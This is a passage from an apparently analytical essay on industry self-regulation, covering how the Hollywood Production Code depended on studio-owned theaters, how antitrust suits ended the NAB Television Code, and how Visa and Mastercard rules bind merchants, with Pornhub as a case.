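The major companies' chains owned only about 20 percent of American theaters, but Koppes reports that those theaters brought in 50 to 80 percent of exhibition revenue. They included the large downtown theaters that showed new films first and charged the highest prices. A small-town theater might wait a year to show the same film.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948) gives more exact figures for 1945. The five companies had interests in 3,137 of the country's 18,076 theaters, or about 17 percent, and those theaters paid 45 percent of the film rental that the eight main distributors received. In the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, at least 70 percent of first-run theaters had ties to one of the five, and 38 of those cities had no independent first-run theater.

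Suppose a film would earn 100 with a seal. If it had no seal and lost theaters that supplied 50 of that, it would have to earn twice as much as usual in the remaining theaters to make up the loss. If it lost theaters that supplied 80, it would have to earn five times as much. Notoriety might sell extra tickets, but few producers could count on it to sell that many. Producers also could not expect a missing seal to go unnoticed, because every approved print displayed its certificate.

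The studios that owned theaters still depended on each other, because their chains were regional. Warner Brothers was strong in Pennsylvania, Loew's in New York and New England, and Paramount in the Midwest and South. Conant (1982), in *The Paramount Decrees Reconsidered*, explains that each of the five companies gave first runs to the films of the other four. A studio's own theaters could give only a small part of its output the best showing. This mutual dependence gave each company a reason to hold its own films to the Code.

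Independent producers had even less choice. According to Conant, a newcomer who wanted to make a film about a controversial subject could not expect to find a national distributor, and the major companies used the Code to reinforce an illegal cartel.

They also used it to keep politics off the screen. Breen objected to films that showed a US senator as a villain or police officials as dishonest. For *Winterset* (1936) he suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic", to avoid what he took for radical propaganda. The Code itself forbade any depiction of homosexuality or of sexual relations between black and white people. Few audiences could see what the PCA had kept out, and because the studios' theaters enforced the Code's prejudices along with the rest of it, a filmmaker who disagreed with the PCA had no comparable outlet.

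### Antitrust attacks on the seal

In July 1938 the US Department of Justice sued the eight companies under the Sherman Act. One charge was that they used the Code to censor the whole industry, and so held back smaller companies that might have competed by making more original films. The association responded by limiting the PCA's authority to questions of decency. Breen's staff still disliked political films such as *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* (1939), but became more careful about saying so. The lawsuit had weakened part of the Code ten years before the Supreme Court decided the case.

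The producer Howard Hughes challenged the seal directly in 1946. The PCA had approved his western *The Outlaw* in 1941, on the condition that the association also approve its advertising. Hughes used posters that the association had rejected, most of them for drawing attention to Jane Russell's breasts. His company then asked a federal court in New York to stop the association from revoking the film's seal. It argued that more than 90 percent of theaters refused unsealed films for fear of losing their supply of sealed ones, and that this amounted to a group boycott.

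In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*, the judge, Bright (1946), refused to grant Hughes's company an injunction. He wrote that the company had accepted the seal on certain terms and could not keep the benefit while breaking them. He also thought that the members' agreement not to distribute unsealed films had a proper purpose, keeping films decent, and that any restraint of trade involved was reasonable.

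The association's victory was limited. Bright was ruling on a request for a temporary order, and Showmen's Trade Review (1946) reported Hughes's reply that the claim for damages had yet to be tried. The judge's willingness to excuse a restraint because of its moral purpose would also be hard to reconcile with later antitrust law.

Bright's reading of the evidence is harder to reconcile with the view that theaters made the Code work. Hughes's company had not named any theater or distributor that had turned down a film for lacking a seal, and the court papers showed that many unsealed films were playing around the country. Those films must have played mostly outside the main distribution system, however. Motion Picture Herald (1946) noted that Hughes's contract with United Artists depended on his keeping the seal, so without it he would have lost his distributor before any theater had to decide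 whether to show the film. If producers expected to be refused, they would rarely release a film without a seal, and a court would find few refusals.

### The studios lose their theaters

The Justice Department's case had paused in 1940, when the major companies agreed to reform some of their practices, and it resumed toward the end of the war. In 1946 a trial court found that the eight companies had fixed ticket prices, imposed block booking and conspired to control which theaters got films first. It ordered distributors to offer each film to the highest responsible bidder, but declined to make the five largest companies sell their theaters.

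On May 3, 1948, the Supreme Court upheld most of the findings but threw out the bidding system, which it thought would favor the richest theaters and draw judges into the daily running of the business. It sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider whether the companies should give up their theaters. A majority also held that vertical integration was not illegal per se and that its legality depended on the companies' purpose and the power it gave them.

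Decrees separated the studios from their theaters over the next four years. RKO, which needed money and had a small chain, agreed first, in November 1948. Paramount followed in February 1949. *Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)*, a French history of the Code's last two decades, attributes Paramount's haste to its interest in television, since a company that defied the Supreme Court could hardly expect the government to grant it broadcasting licenses. Warner Brothers and Fox settled in 1951 and Loew's in 1952. The trial court had also banned compulsory block booking, so theaters could now choose films one at a time.

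The Code remained in force after these changes. The association, renamed the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) in 1945, still ran the PCA, and its members still promised to distribute only films with a seal. But the separated theater companies had no studio to protect. If an unsealed film could fill their seats, refusing it would cost them money and mainly benefit others.

### The Moon Is Blue

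The director Otto Preminger tested this in 1953 with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy he had already staged on Broadway. A young actress meets an architect, goes to his apartment for dinner and talks frankly about seduction and her intention to remain a virgin until she marries. Nothing improper happens, and he proposes the next day.

Breen had warned Paramount and Warner Brothers against buying the play in 1951. Preminger made the film independently, with United Artists as his distributor, and accepted only a few of the PCA's changes. In April 1953 Breen refused the seal because of the film's "unacceptably light attitude towards seduction, illicit sex, chastity and virginity". The MPAA's board rejected Preminger's appeal in May. The Legion of Decency condemned the film in June because its leaders did not want to appear more lenient than Breen, although most of its volunteer reviewers had voted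 for a milder rating.

United Artists then left the MPAA, which freed it from the $25,000 fine, and released the film without a seal. TCM's *The Moon Is Blue* calls this the first time a major Hollywood company had dared to do so. One chain, Fox West Coast, canceled its bookings. But in early July three large companies, Stanley Warner, United Paramount and National Theatres, which together had 2,400 theaters, agreed to show the film. All three had grown out of chains that studios in the association once owned. Five years earlier those studios could have kept an unsealed film out of the same theaters.

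The film earned about $4 million, which made it the fifteenth-biggest hit of the year in the United States. A distributor's advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953) claimed a larger figure, $8.5 million at the box office in 21 weeks, from more than 3,300 theaters in the United States and Canada. The two numbers are probably compatible, because theaters keep part of their ticket sales. According to Conant, the distributor's share was later about 45 percent on average, which would be $3.8 million of the $8.5 million.

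Many theaters would not show the film. By 1954 it had played in almost 3,500, a small part of the total, according to an advertisement described in Harrison's Reports (1954). Police in New Jersey stopped screenings, and three state boards banned the film while four approved it. But Preminger did not need every theater. The advertisement said that in 68 cities the film had taken in 81 percent more than *High Noon*, a successful western from 1952.

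Suppose the dispute over the seal produced all of this advantage, which is a generous assumption. An unsealed film could then lose theaters that normally supplied about 45 percent of revenue and still break even with a sealed one, since 1.81 × 0.55 is roughly 1. When the studios' chains brought in 50 to 80 percent of revenue and acted together, even a scandal on this scale would not have paid. It paid in 1953 because most of those chains now made their own decisions. An advertisement is poor evidence for the size of the effect, and *High Noon* is an arbitrary comparison, but a smaller advantage would only have made theater access more important.

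Other companies soon bypassed the PCA too. RKO released *The French Line* without a seal while it was still a member of the MPAA. Film Bulletin (1954) reported in January that the film had set a house record of $57,000 in its first six days at a St. Louis theater. Some major studios set up subsidiaries to distribute foreign films, and sometimes American ones, without going through the PCA. United Artists rejoined the MPAA, then left again in 1955 when the PCA rejected Preminger's film about heroin addiction, *The Man with the Golden Arm*.

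### Other explanations for the decline

The studios' loss of their theaters coincided with several other changes that could have undermined the Code.

The most important change was legal. In 1950 the distributor Joseph Burstyn released *The Miracle* in New York. The short Italian film is about a simple-minded peasant who believes that Saint Joseph has made her pregnant. Catholic leaders attacked it, and the state withdrew its license because it judged the film sacrilegious. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the ban. It held that the First Amendment protects films, reversing its 1915 position, and that a state may not ban a film for offending a religion.

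The studios had adopted the Code largely to keep government censors away, so a ruling that weakened the censors also weakened the reason for having a Code. The effect was gradual because the Court had left room for some censorship, and seven state boards were still operating in the early 1950s. United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue* despite the risk of bans, and fought some of the bans that followed in court. *Burstyn* made those cases easier to win, but it did not require any theater owner to show the film. By 1965, after further defeats in court, only four state boards were still actively censoring films.

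Television and a shrinking audience gave studios a new reason to take risks. Conant estimates that indoor theaters sold 3.4 billion tickets in 1948, 1.0 billion in 1958 and 550 million in 1967. Families could now watch harmless entertainment at home for free, so films had to offer something else. Hard times had also pushed the studios toward sexual content in the early 1930s, but in 1934 the major companies could use their theaters to restore discipline. They no longer had those theaters in the 1950s.

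Foreign and Hollywood films both showed that adult subjects could sell. Roberto Rossellini's *Open City*, made for about $18,000, took in $3 million in the United States after it opened there in 1946, despite scenes of torture and drug dealing. The PCA approved it, apparently because its New York office expected only a small audience of enthusiasts. Hollywood's *A Streetcar Named Desire* (1951) earned $4.2 million. It needed 68 changes to win the PCA's seal and more cuts to satisfy the Legion, but it still dealt with rape and mental collapse.

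Changing taste is harder to assess. Audiences had already bought tickets to daring films in 1932. By 1953 opinion had changed among people who did not go to such films but could make trouble for them. In 1934, by the association's own count, 128 newspapers approved of the Legion's campaign and only 20 opposed it. In 1953 many reviewers defended *The Moon Is Blue*, and the *New York Times* critic thought it as moral as a Sunday school book. The Legion's campaign that summer scared off few theaters. A united front of studio-owned theaters might have kept Preminger's film out, but the refusal would have been less popular than in 1934 and more open to a lawsuit.

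These changes explain why producers wanted to break the Code and why nobody rebuilt the means of enforcing it. The separation of theaters from studios better explains why breaking it became profitable when it did. Their effects are hard to distinguish completely because the antitrust decrees, *Burstyn* and the fall in attendance all came within a few years of each other.

### Why the Code lasted until 1968

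The Code survived for another fifteen years after this public defeat, partly because the PCA asked for less. Geoffrey Shurlock, who replaced Breen in 1954, was more flexible. He had called *Tea and Sympathy*, a story about a schoolboy whose classmates think he is homosexual, unacceptable for nearly two years, but he gave way and approved it in August 1955, when two other distributors were releasing films without a seal or preparing to. *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of film controls in the 1950s, cites a scholar who believes that he compromised to protect what remained of the PCA's authority. In 1956 the MPAA revised the Code to allow films to deal with drug addiction and abortion, and in 1961 *The Moon Is Blue* received a seal when it was reissued.

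A studio that could get almost any subject approved had little reason to leave the system, and the seal still helped it answer critics in Congress, where senators held hearings on films and juvenile crime in 1955. The seal also gave some protection against local censors, who still had legal power. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a city's power to require distributors to submit films to censors before showing them. A writer for *Look* magazine concluded in 1959 that the industry kept the Code only as a buffer against worse censorship.

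The Catholic Church could still hurt a film as well. In 1956 Shurlock gave a seal to *Baby Doll*, about a man's marriage to a childish nineteen-year-old. The Legion condemned it anyway, and bishops threatened some theaters with six-month boycotts if they showed it. Its director, Elia Kazan, later admitted that the campaign had done damage and that the film never made a profit. By this time a theater owner had more to fear from local Catholics than from the MPAA, since *The Moon Is Blue* had survived without a seal.

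The obvious replacement was a system of age ratings, which Britain already had. Hollywood had resisted the idea since the 1930s, and Koppes traces this to the studios' ownership of theaters. The studios had borrowed heavily to build them and needed to fill them with people of every age, so they preferred one standard for all films to a category that excluded children. The studios lost that motive when they sold the theaters, but the new owners still had it. In 1959 the theater owners were still among the strongest opponents of ratings, because teenagers were some of their best customers.

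In 1968 the MPAA replaced the Code with ratings based on the age groups a film suited. Producers no longer had to remove scenes to satisfy the association, although a film with strong content might lose its younger audience. Submitting a film was voluntary, but anyone who did not submit one had to accept an X, the adults-only rating.

In *Tropic Film Corp. v. Paramount Pictures Corp.*, the company behind a film of Henry Miller's novel *Tropic of Cancer* soon argued that its X rating amounted to a boycott that shut it out of the market. The court refused a preliminary injunction. It had seen no evidence that any theater had agreed not to show the film, and it could not tell whether an X would reduce ticket sales or increase them. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the MPAA applied the ratings unevenly, but Conant reports that a congressional inquiry found no discrimination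 against independent producers.

Ratings have now lasted longer than the Code did, even though the MPAA's members can no longer shut a film out of most theaters. Ratings require less of studios and theaters than the Code did. A studio can make the film it wants, and a theater that enforces the age limits gains the trust of local parents even if the theater across town does not enforce them. The MPAA could maintain the ratings without asking theaters to turn away profitable films because it no longer tried to decide what adults could see.

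## Broadcasting: the Television Code and the antitrust suit that ended it

American television adopted its own code while Hollywood's was weakening. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade association, put its Television Code into effect in March 1952 and dropped it in early 1983. The Code covered sex and violence in programs and limited how much advertising a station could show. Stations that followed it could display a seal. Before 1948, films had needed the Production Code's seal to play in the best theaters. Television stations could broadcast without NAB's seal, so something else must have given the Television Code its force.

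### Radio codes before television

In 1926 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) tried to uphold a rule in a market that anyone could enter. The US attorney general had concluded that the government had no power to control who broadcast on which frequency, and stations began moving to whatever wavelengths they liked. NAB asked all 536 stations to sign a "certificate of promise" to keep to their old frequencies and hours. *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (MacCarthy 1995) reports that only 150 signed, while about five new stations opened each week. The resulting interference lasted until a 1927 law gave a federal commission the power to license stations.

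Licensing kept most newcomers out and gave the remaining stations a license they could lose. But NAB had no real way to enforce its first radio codes, and stations largely ignored them. In 1938 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had taken over licensing, warned broadcasters that someone else would police them if they did not police themselves. NAB responded the next year with a stricter code and a committee to enforce it.

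The committee's first target was Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest notorious for antisemitic broadcasts, who bought time on stations around the country. The 1939 code banned the sale of time for controversial views. Stations began to turn him away, and by mid-September 1940 he was off the air. The American Civil Liberties Union approved, because the stations carrying Coughlin had not given his opponents enough time to reply. But the same rule could have silenced any controversial speaker who had to buy airtime. In 1945 the FCC ruled that stations should sell time for controversial views, and NAB reduced its radio code to an unenforced guide.

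The Television Code also began as a response to a threat from Washington. In 1951 Senator William Benton proposed a citizens' board to report to Congress each year on how well broadcasters served the public, and NAB started drafting the Code that summer. In a university thesis on the radio and television codes, Anderson found that most later changes to their program standards were responses to criticism from the government and the public.

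### What the Code required

The program standards borrowed from the film code and were mostly vague. They barred "excessively violent" material, for example, and required stories to show that violence and illicit sex led to punishment. The advertising standards kept hard liquor off the air and set exact limits on commercials. The limits in force in 1981 appear in an appendix to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982). They covered commercials, promotions and most other material that was not part of a program:

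| Minutes allowed per hour | Network affiliates | Independent stations |
|---|---|---|
| Prime time | 9.5 | 14 |
| Other hours | 16 | 16 |
| Children's programs, weekends | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Children's programs, weekdays | 12 | 12 |

Affiliates could add 30 seconds of promotions in prime time. Other rules limited how often commercials could interrupt a program and how many could run in a row. One rule prohibited advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds.

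Any station could subscribe to the Code, whether or not it belonged to NAB. In 1978 more than 65 percent of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for an estimated 85 percent of all viewing, according to federal judge Harold Greene's 1982 opinion in the antitrust case against the Code, *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*. Over 93 percent of network affiliates in the fifty largest markets subscribed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint in that case, *United States of America v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1979).

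### Why stations complied

NAB's Code Authority had a budget of about $770,000 a year and checked each station's program logs for one or two five-day periods annually. NAB could suspend a station for "continuing, willful or gross" violations, and a suspended station lost the seal. One Code official testified that the threat worked because stations did not want others to see them "bucking what appears to be a good system".

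The three national networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, probably mattered more. They supplied affiliates with programs that already contained commercials, and the affiliates' contracts required them to broadcast both. Once the networks followed the Code, hundreds of stations automatically carried compliant evening schedules. The networks could also refuse advertisers. NAB told another federal agency that national advertisers had to make sure their commercials complied "in order to gain access to the networks". According to NAB, many stations that did not subscribe to the Code also followed it.

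Licensing also gave stations a reason to follow the Code. The FCC did not penalize violations, but it commented favorably on compliance in several renewal cases. In 1963 it proposed making the Code's advertising limits compulsory for all stations. It dropped the proposal after the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop it, but for a time it still used the limits to decide which renewals its staff could approve on their own. In the gatekeeper model, a station that violated the Code had a low chance of being punished but could lose its entire revenue.

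The advertising limits could also make broadcasters money. Suppose every station sold 10 percent more advertising time and this lowered the price of time by 15 percent. Each station's revenue would fall by 6.5 percent, because 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935. A station that added the time alone would hardly affect the price and would gain nearly 10 percent. Broadcasters in this position would profit from a limit that bound them all. In its manual, NAB described self-regulation as "insurance" for licensees' profits, although its officials swore that the rules' only purpose was to protect viewers from too many commercials.

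The Code was weaker where restraint would have cost broadcasters more revenue. In the 1960s cigarettes brought in about 10 percent of broadcast advertising revenue, and MacCarthy says this kept NAB from restricting cigarette commercials even as concern about smoking grew. Congress eventually banned the commercials.

Nobody established how much difference the advertising limits made. Greene thought the Code had a strong influence, relying largely on NAB's own statements about its power, but reports by the FCC and an attorney general had called it ineffective. Greene later noted a lack of evidence that every subscribing station used all the advertising time the Code allowed. Some stations may have stayed below the limit anyway for fear of annoying viewers.

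### The Family Viewing Hour

In 1974 a House committee told the FCC to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity on television. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, believed that regulating program content would violate the First Amendment. He met with network executives and suggested that they keep the early evening suitable for children, while warning in speeches that legislation or regulation might follow if the industry did nothing.

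CBS then asked NAB to write such a policy into the Code. The Code's board approved it in February 1975 and gave NAB the final say over enforcement. From that fall, entertainment between 7 and 9 p.m. Eastern time had to suit a general family audience. The policy, quoted in *It's All In the Family*, allowed occasional exceptions if the broadcaster warned viewers. The networks moved most action shows to later hours. The popular comedy *All in the Family* moved to 9 p.m., although CBS said this was an ordinary scheduling decision.

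Television writers and producers sued in October 1975 and won in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976). The federal court in California held that Wiley had pressured the networks and NAB into a policy they did not want. It said each station had a duty to choose its own programs and could not delegate that duty to NAB, and it called the policy a "joint attempt to monopolize the nation's airwaves". The court prohibited NAB from enforcing the policy and the networks from agreeing with NAB to follow it, but a network could still adopt the same policy on its own.

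An appeals court overturned the decision in 1979 because the FCC should have considered the matter first. In September 1983 the FCC ruled that Wiley had used permissible persuasion and that the industry had acted voluntarily. The FCC was judging its own former chairman, and the California court had reached the opposite conclusion after a detailed review of the meetings. In both accounts, the idea came from Wiley, whose agency renewed the stations' licenses, so the policy is poor evidence that private firms will restrain themselves without government pressure.

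A campaign outside the Code soon had a clearer effect on television violence. In 1976 a coalition that included the national Parent-Teachers Association and the American Medical Association began publicizing which companies advertised in violent programs and threatened a boycott. Advertisers moved their money elsewhere, and the networks added no new action shows for the 1977–78 season. The threat to advertisers' reputations worked quickly, but only while the coalition kept it up. The coalition declared victory and turned to other matters, and action shows returned in the mid-1980s.

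### The Justice Department's lawsuit

The Justice Department sued NAB on June 14, 1979, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The suit challenged the Code's advertising standards but not its program standards. It covered the limits on advertising time, the limits on interruptions and consecutive announcements, and the multiple-product rule. The department argued that these rules restricted the supply of advertising time and so raised its price, at the expense of advertisers and ultimately of consumers.

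Both sides asked for judgment without a trial, and Greene ruled on March 3, 1982. The government mainly argued that an agreement among competitors to limit supply is illegal per se. Greene accepted this as the general rule but doubted that it applied to the Code's limits on advertising time. The airwaves could carry only so many stations, each station had limited airtime, and the FCC required stations to serve the public interest. These constraints might have limited advertising even without the Code. He therefore chose the rule of reason, under which a trial would have to establish whether the Code actually restricted supply and whether this had more than a trivial effect on price. One way to find out was to compare stations that subscribed to the Code with those that did not.

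He also sent the rules on interruptions and consecutive announcements to trial. These rules made stations' schedules more alike, which might have made prices easier to compare or easier to fix, and neither side had offered much evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) explains one effect the government objected to. A station that sold commercials shorter than 30 seconds would reach the maximum number of announcements before it had filled the permitted time, so the rules in effect set a minimum length for commercials.

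Greene condemned only the multiple-product rule without a trial. It required a company that wanted to promote two unrelated products in one commercial to buy a full minute, even if 30 seconds was enough. On a popular network program, the extra half minute could cost well over $100,000. Large companies could afford this, but a small one could not use part of a 30-second commercial for an established product to launch a new one. The special features of broadcasting didn't help NAB, because a shortage of frequencies does not change how much time an advertiser needs. The rule artificially raised demand for commercial time, and Greene compared it to tying, in which a seller makes customers buy something they don't want to get something they do. NAB said the rule reduced clutter, but Greene replied that a 60-second commercial for four products creates as much clutter as a 30-second commercial for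 two.

NAB also argued that the Code was voluntary. Greene answered that most cartels are voluntary in the sense that no court will force members to comply. The Code was an agreement between competitors, with more visible sanctions than most such agreements. A single station could probably have legally required advertisers to buy a minimum amount of time, because advertisers could have gone to a competitor, but the agreement between stations removed that option.

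NAB's longest argument was that the Code served the public by preventing excessive advertising. Greene held that he could not consider this even if it was true. He relied on a 1978 Supreme Court decision, which came 32 years after Judge Bright's ruling on the Production Code. The case concerned a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price and argued that competitive bidding would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Court refused to weigh that danger because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make exceptions. Favorable remarks about the Code from the FCC and members of Congress did not help NAB either, because none of them amounted to an antitrust exemption.

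NAB appealed, then settled in July 1982. Under the consent decree, which the court entered on November 23, NAB had to cancel all three kinds of rule. For ten years it could not enforce or suggest limits on the amount, length or placement of commercials. Stations could still set limits individually and could lobby together for legislation. The government agreed not to oppose NAB's request to have the March ruling erased. Because the case never went to trial, the court never determined how the Code had affected prices.

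### Why NAB dropped the whole Code

The decree did not affect the program standards or the other advertising standards, including those on liquor. But in the first week of January 1983, NAB's executive committee recommended disbanding the boards that ran the television and radio codes. The full board was due to vote later that month. MacCarthy writes that NAB abandoned the entire Code shortly after the decree.

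Much of the Code was already out of use. In an editorial welcoming the committee's vote, Broadcasting's *The Fifth Estate* said that NAB had suspended the program standards of both codes after the 1976 ruling on family viewing. NAB had also suspended the time limits when its lawyers pointed out that private plaintiffs could sue for triple damages. In 1977 the networks sold more than $3.2 billion of advertising, so if the Code had raised their prices by just 1 percent, a year's overcharge would have been about $32 million and triple damages about $96 million.

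Antitrust law only partly explains why the industry gave up the Code. The trade newsletter Television Digest (1983) reported in its forecast for the year that a bill letting NAB reinstate the Code would have had a good chance in both houses of Congress if the industry had asked for it. MacCarthy found that broadcasters had begun to see themselves as speakers with full First Amendment rights, which a new code might threaten. They also had less to fear from the government, because the FCC's new chairman, Mark Fowler, thought television stations should face no more regulation than newspapers.

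When the Code ended, cable had reached about 35 percent of American homes, but the three networks still dominated national television. They could still refuse a commercial or a program, but the courts had made it risky for them to do so together, and a friendlier FCC had removed much of their reason to try. Competition from cable therefore does not fully explain the end of the Code.

### Advertising and liquor after the Code

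NAB's president, Edward Fritts, called the day of the settlement "a sad day for the American public". *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* (The Press, 1982) reports that the networks' representatives, by contrast, expected no immediate change in the number or content of commercials and said that any change was likely to come from independent stations. An FCC guideline of 16 minutes of commercials an hour remained in place for the time being.

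Children's programs lost more protection. In 1974 the FCC had decided not to write its own limits on advertising to children because the Code already had them. When the settlement threatened these limits, the campaign group Action for Children's Television asked the court to spare them. Greene (1982), in *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, sympathized with the group's aim but refused. He suggested that it lobby individual stations or the FCC, and repeated that exemptions had to come from Congress. The FCC had relied on a private norm that another branch of the government then eliminated. Congress later set legal limits in the Children's Television Act of 1990, which allowed 10.5 minutes of commercials an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays, the same weekday limit as the Code's.

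The ban on liquor commercials lasted longer without NAB. By January 1983 some radio stations in the Midwest and New England had accepted liquor advertising or seriously considered it, but public outrage made them turn it down, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commercials unlimited*. The distillers' trade association had its own ban on broadcast advertising. In 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, bought time on a Texas television station, and the association dropped its ban later that year. The major networks continued to refuse liquor commercials, each under its own policy. Reputation and the distillers' own restraint had preserved the norm for more than a decade, but following it also cost most broadcasters little, since few distillers were offering them money.

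### An exemption to write rules but not to enforce them

Television violence was more expensive to give up. In the late 1980s Senator Paul Simon asked the networks why they had no joint standards on it, and they replied that antitrust law made it risky to meet and write them. Simon proposed a temporary exemption. The House approved its version by 399 votes to 18 in August 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First Off*. Broadcasters supported the bill because they feared compulsory rules, but they worried that anyone left out of the talks might sue them.

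The Television Program Improvement Act, which became law on December 1, 1990, gave networks, stations, cable companies, producers and their trade associations a three-year antitrust exemption for joint discussions and agreements (U.S. Code, *Television program improvement*, 2017). The exemption covered only developing and distributing voluntary guidelines to reduce the harm done by violent programs, and it did not apply to anything that resulted in a boycott. The three networks could agree that gratuitous violence was wrong, for example, but could not agree to reject a producer's violent series. If one network rejected the series, the producer could still offer it to the other two or to a cable channel.

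Little happened at first. The NAB had issued new principles on violence in June 1990, before the law passed, and had said it would not interpret or enforce them. A few meetings followed in 1991. In December 1992, after a year of growing public concern, ABC, NBC and CBS announced joint standards on violence. The networks said the standards were consistent with their existing policies and that each would keep judging its own programs.

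The standards had an early test in May 1993, one of the months when ratings help set advertising prices and networks compete hardest for viewers. The *Washington Post*'s television critic called the schedule "Murder Month". At a Senate hearing that month, one senator told the industry to use its exemption or expect Congress to "come down harder". In June the networks agreed to broadcast warnings before violent programs. A congressman called their code "laughable" the next day, and other members of Congress proposed restricting violent programs to late hours or requiring televisions to have a "V-chip" so parents could block such programs.

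In February 1994, after the exemption had expired, the four broadcast networks, by now including Fox, agreed to commission a yearly public assessment of violence in their programs, and a group of cable companies agreed to hire an outside monitor. Simon had suggested monitoring and promised in return to oppose legislation for the time being. The same critic found the May 1994 schedule less violent than the previous year's. One less violent schedule is thin evidence of a lasting change, and threats from Congress could explain it as well as the standards could. MacCarthy points out that a network that broke the standards faced bad publicity but no penalty from the industry, and he expected competition to weaken such standards unless politicians kept drawing attention to violations.

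Cable made it harder for broadcasters to cut violence, because one that gave up a violent program could now lose viewers to dozens of competitors, many of which had never followed the Television Code. A 1992 *TV Guide* study counted 1,846 violent acts in a single day of television and found the broadcast networks mild compared with cable channels.

The exemption may also have been unnecessary. In November 1993 the Association of Independent Television Stations (1993) asked the Justice Department whether, once the law expired, it could continue its own program of guidelines on violence and suggested warnings for viewers. The association said that all its members and 53 other stations had adopted the program or had similar policies of their own, but this does not show how many stations had changed anything.

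The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994) said that the department had no present intention of challenging the program. It compared the guidelines to reasonable safety standards, which can help competition by reassuring customers and increasing demand for a product. Parents who trusted the warnings might let their children watch more television. The department said the 1982 case was different because the Code's advertising rules had manipulated the supply and price of commercial time.

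This reasoning gave joint safety standards a better defense than the one NAB had tried. NAB had asked Greene to weigh the public interest against competition, while the department treated consumer safety as a possible benefit to competition. But the department approved the guidelines because they would not be enforced. No station had to follow them to join the association, each chose its own programs, and nobody planned a boycott. The letter also left the department free to sue if the program proved anticompetitive in practice. Anyone drafting an exemption for AI labs would have to decide whether to let them exclude companies that don't follow the standards, a power Congress did not give broadcasters.

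In 1996 Congress required most new televisions to include the V-chip, which let parents block violent programs at home whether or not any network had agreed to stop showing them.

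## Payments: card network rules on what merchants may sell

The Television Code was open to an antitrust suit because it was an agreement among competing stations. A card network can limit what merchants sell without its competitors' consent. Visa and Mastercard, the two largest in the United States, each write their own rules, and a business that breaks them can lose the ability to take cards. Both networks once belonged to their member banks, so courts could treat their rules as agreements among those banks. Mastercard sold shares to the public in 2006 and Visa in 2008. Since then, a network's rule about merchants has looked more like one company's decision, which is harder to challenge under antitrust law.

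Visa handles more than 60 percent of US debit card transactions, which are worth over $4 trillion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa Bid to Throw Out US Antitrust Case Denied as ‘Premature’* (2025). That share alone contributes at least 3,600 points to the HHI, twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. In credit cards, Visa and Mastercard together handle roughly three-quarters of US spending, and American Express handles most of the rest. An online store that dropped Visa or Mastercard would turn away many customers, so in practice it has to follow both networks' rules.

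### How a network binds a merchant

A store that accepts Mastercard normally signs a contract with an acquirer rather than with Mastercard. An acquirer is a bank that holds a license from the network and collects card payments for merchants. Many online stores deal with a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal, which needs an acquirer of its own. An instruction from the network may therefore pass through both an acquirer and a processor before it reaches the store.

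In its June rulebook, Mastercard (2026) requires acquirers to put its main standards into their merchant contracts, monitor merchants continuously and answer for merchants' violations, even when they work through a processor. Mastercard fines the acquirer, whose own contracts normally let it recover the money from the processor or the merchant.

Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, on "illegal or brand-damaging" transactions, bars any sale that breaks the law or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may hurt its reputation. Examples include images of bestiality or nonconsensual sex that are "patently offensive" and lack serious artistic value, but the rule also covers anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable. An acquirer can owe $200,000 for each offending merchant, or $2,500 a day if it can prove that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, so it saves money by catching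 violations early.

A store that loses its account cannot easily open another at a different bank. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), an acquirer that drops a merchant for certain reasons, including a breach of network rules, must add the merchant and its owners to a shared list called MATCH within five days. Every acquirer must check the list before signing a new merchant, and entries stay on it for five years. Merchants that break American Express's rules can end up on the same list. An acquirer may still accept a listed merchant, but LegitScript's *BRAM and VIRP Basics* (2023), an information sheet for acquirers, notes that a listing may affect its decision or lead it to impose conditions.

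Card networks fit the gatekeeper model in that exclusion would cost most online stores a very large share of their revenue, but detection is their weak point. A network sees the merchant, the date and the amount, but usually not which video or game the customer bought, so it depends heavily on journalists, campaigners and courts to point out violations.

### Pornhub, 2020 to 2022

On December 4, 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof reported that Pornhub, one of the world's most visited pornography sites, carried videos of rape and child sexual abuse. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. On December 8 Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from unverified users. Two days later Mastercard stopped allowing its cards on the site, saying it had found illegal content there, and Visa suspended payments. The following week Pornhub removed all videos from unverified users,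 which made up most of its library.

The card networks were only partly responsible for Pornhub's new upload policy. Pornhub made the change before it lost card payments, when it was also facing public anger and the prospect of new laws. The site was free to watch and earned most of its revenue from advertising, so losing card payments reduced its revenue by a smaller share than it would have for a store. It stayed in business and took cryptocurrency for its paid service.

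In July 2022 a federal judge in California allowed a woman to pursue claims against Visa over a video of her on Pornhub, made when she was thirteen. Within a week, Mastercard (2022) told banks to suspend payments to TrafficJunky, which sold advertising on Pornhub, saying the ruling had revealed advertising revenue that appeared to fund the site indirectly. Visa also suspended TrafficJunky. The networks had not acted against this revenue for more than a year and a half, and they did so when a court suggested that a network might owe damages. Fear of liability may therefore be as good an explanation for their strictness as concern for their brands.

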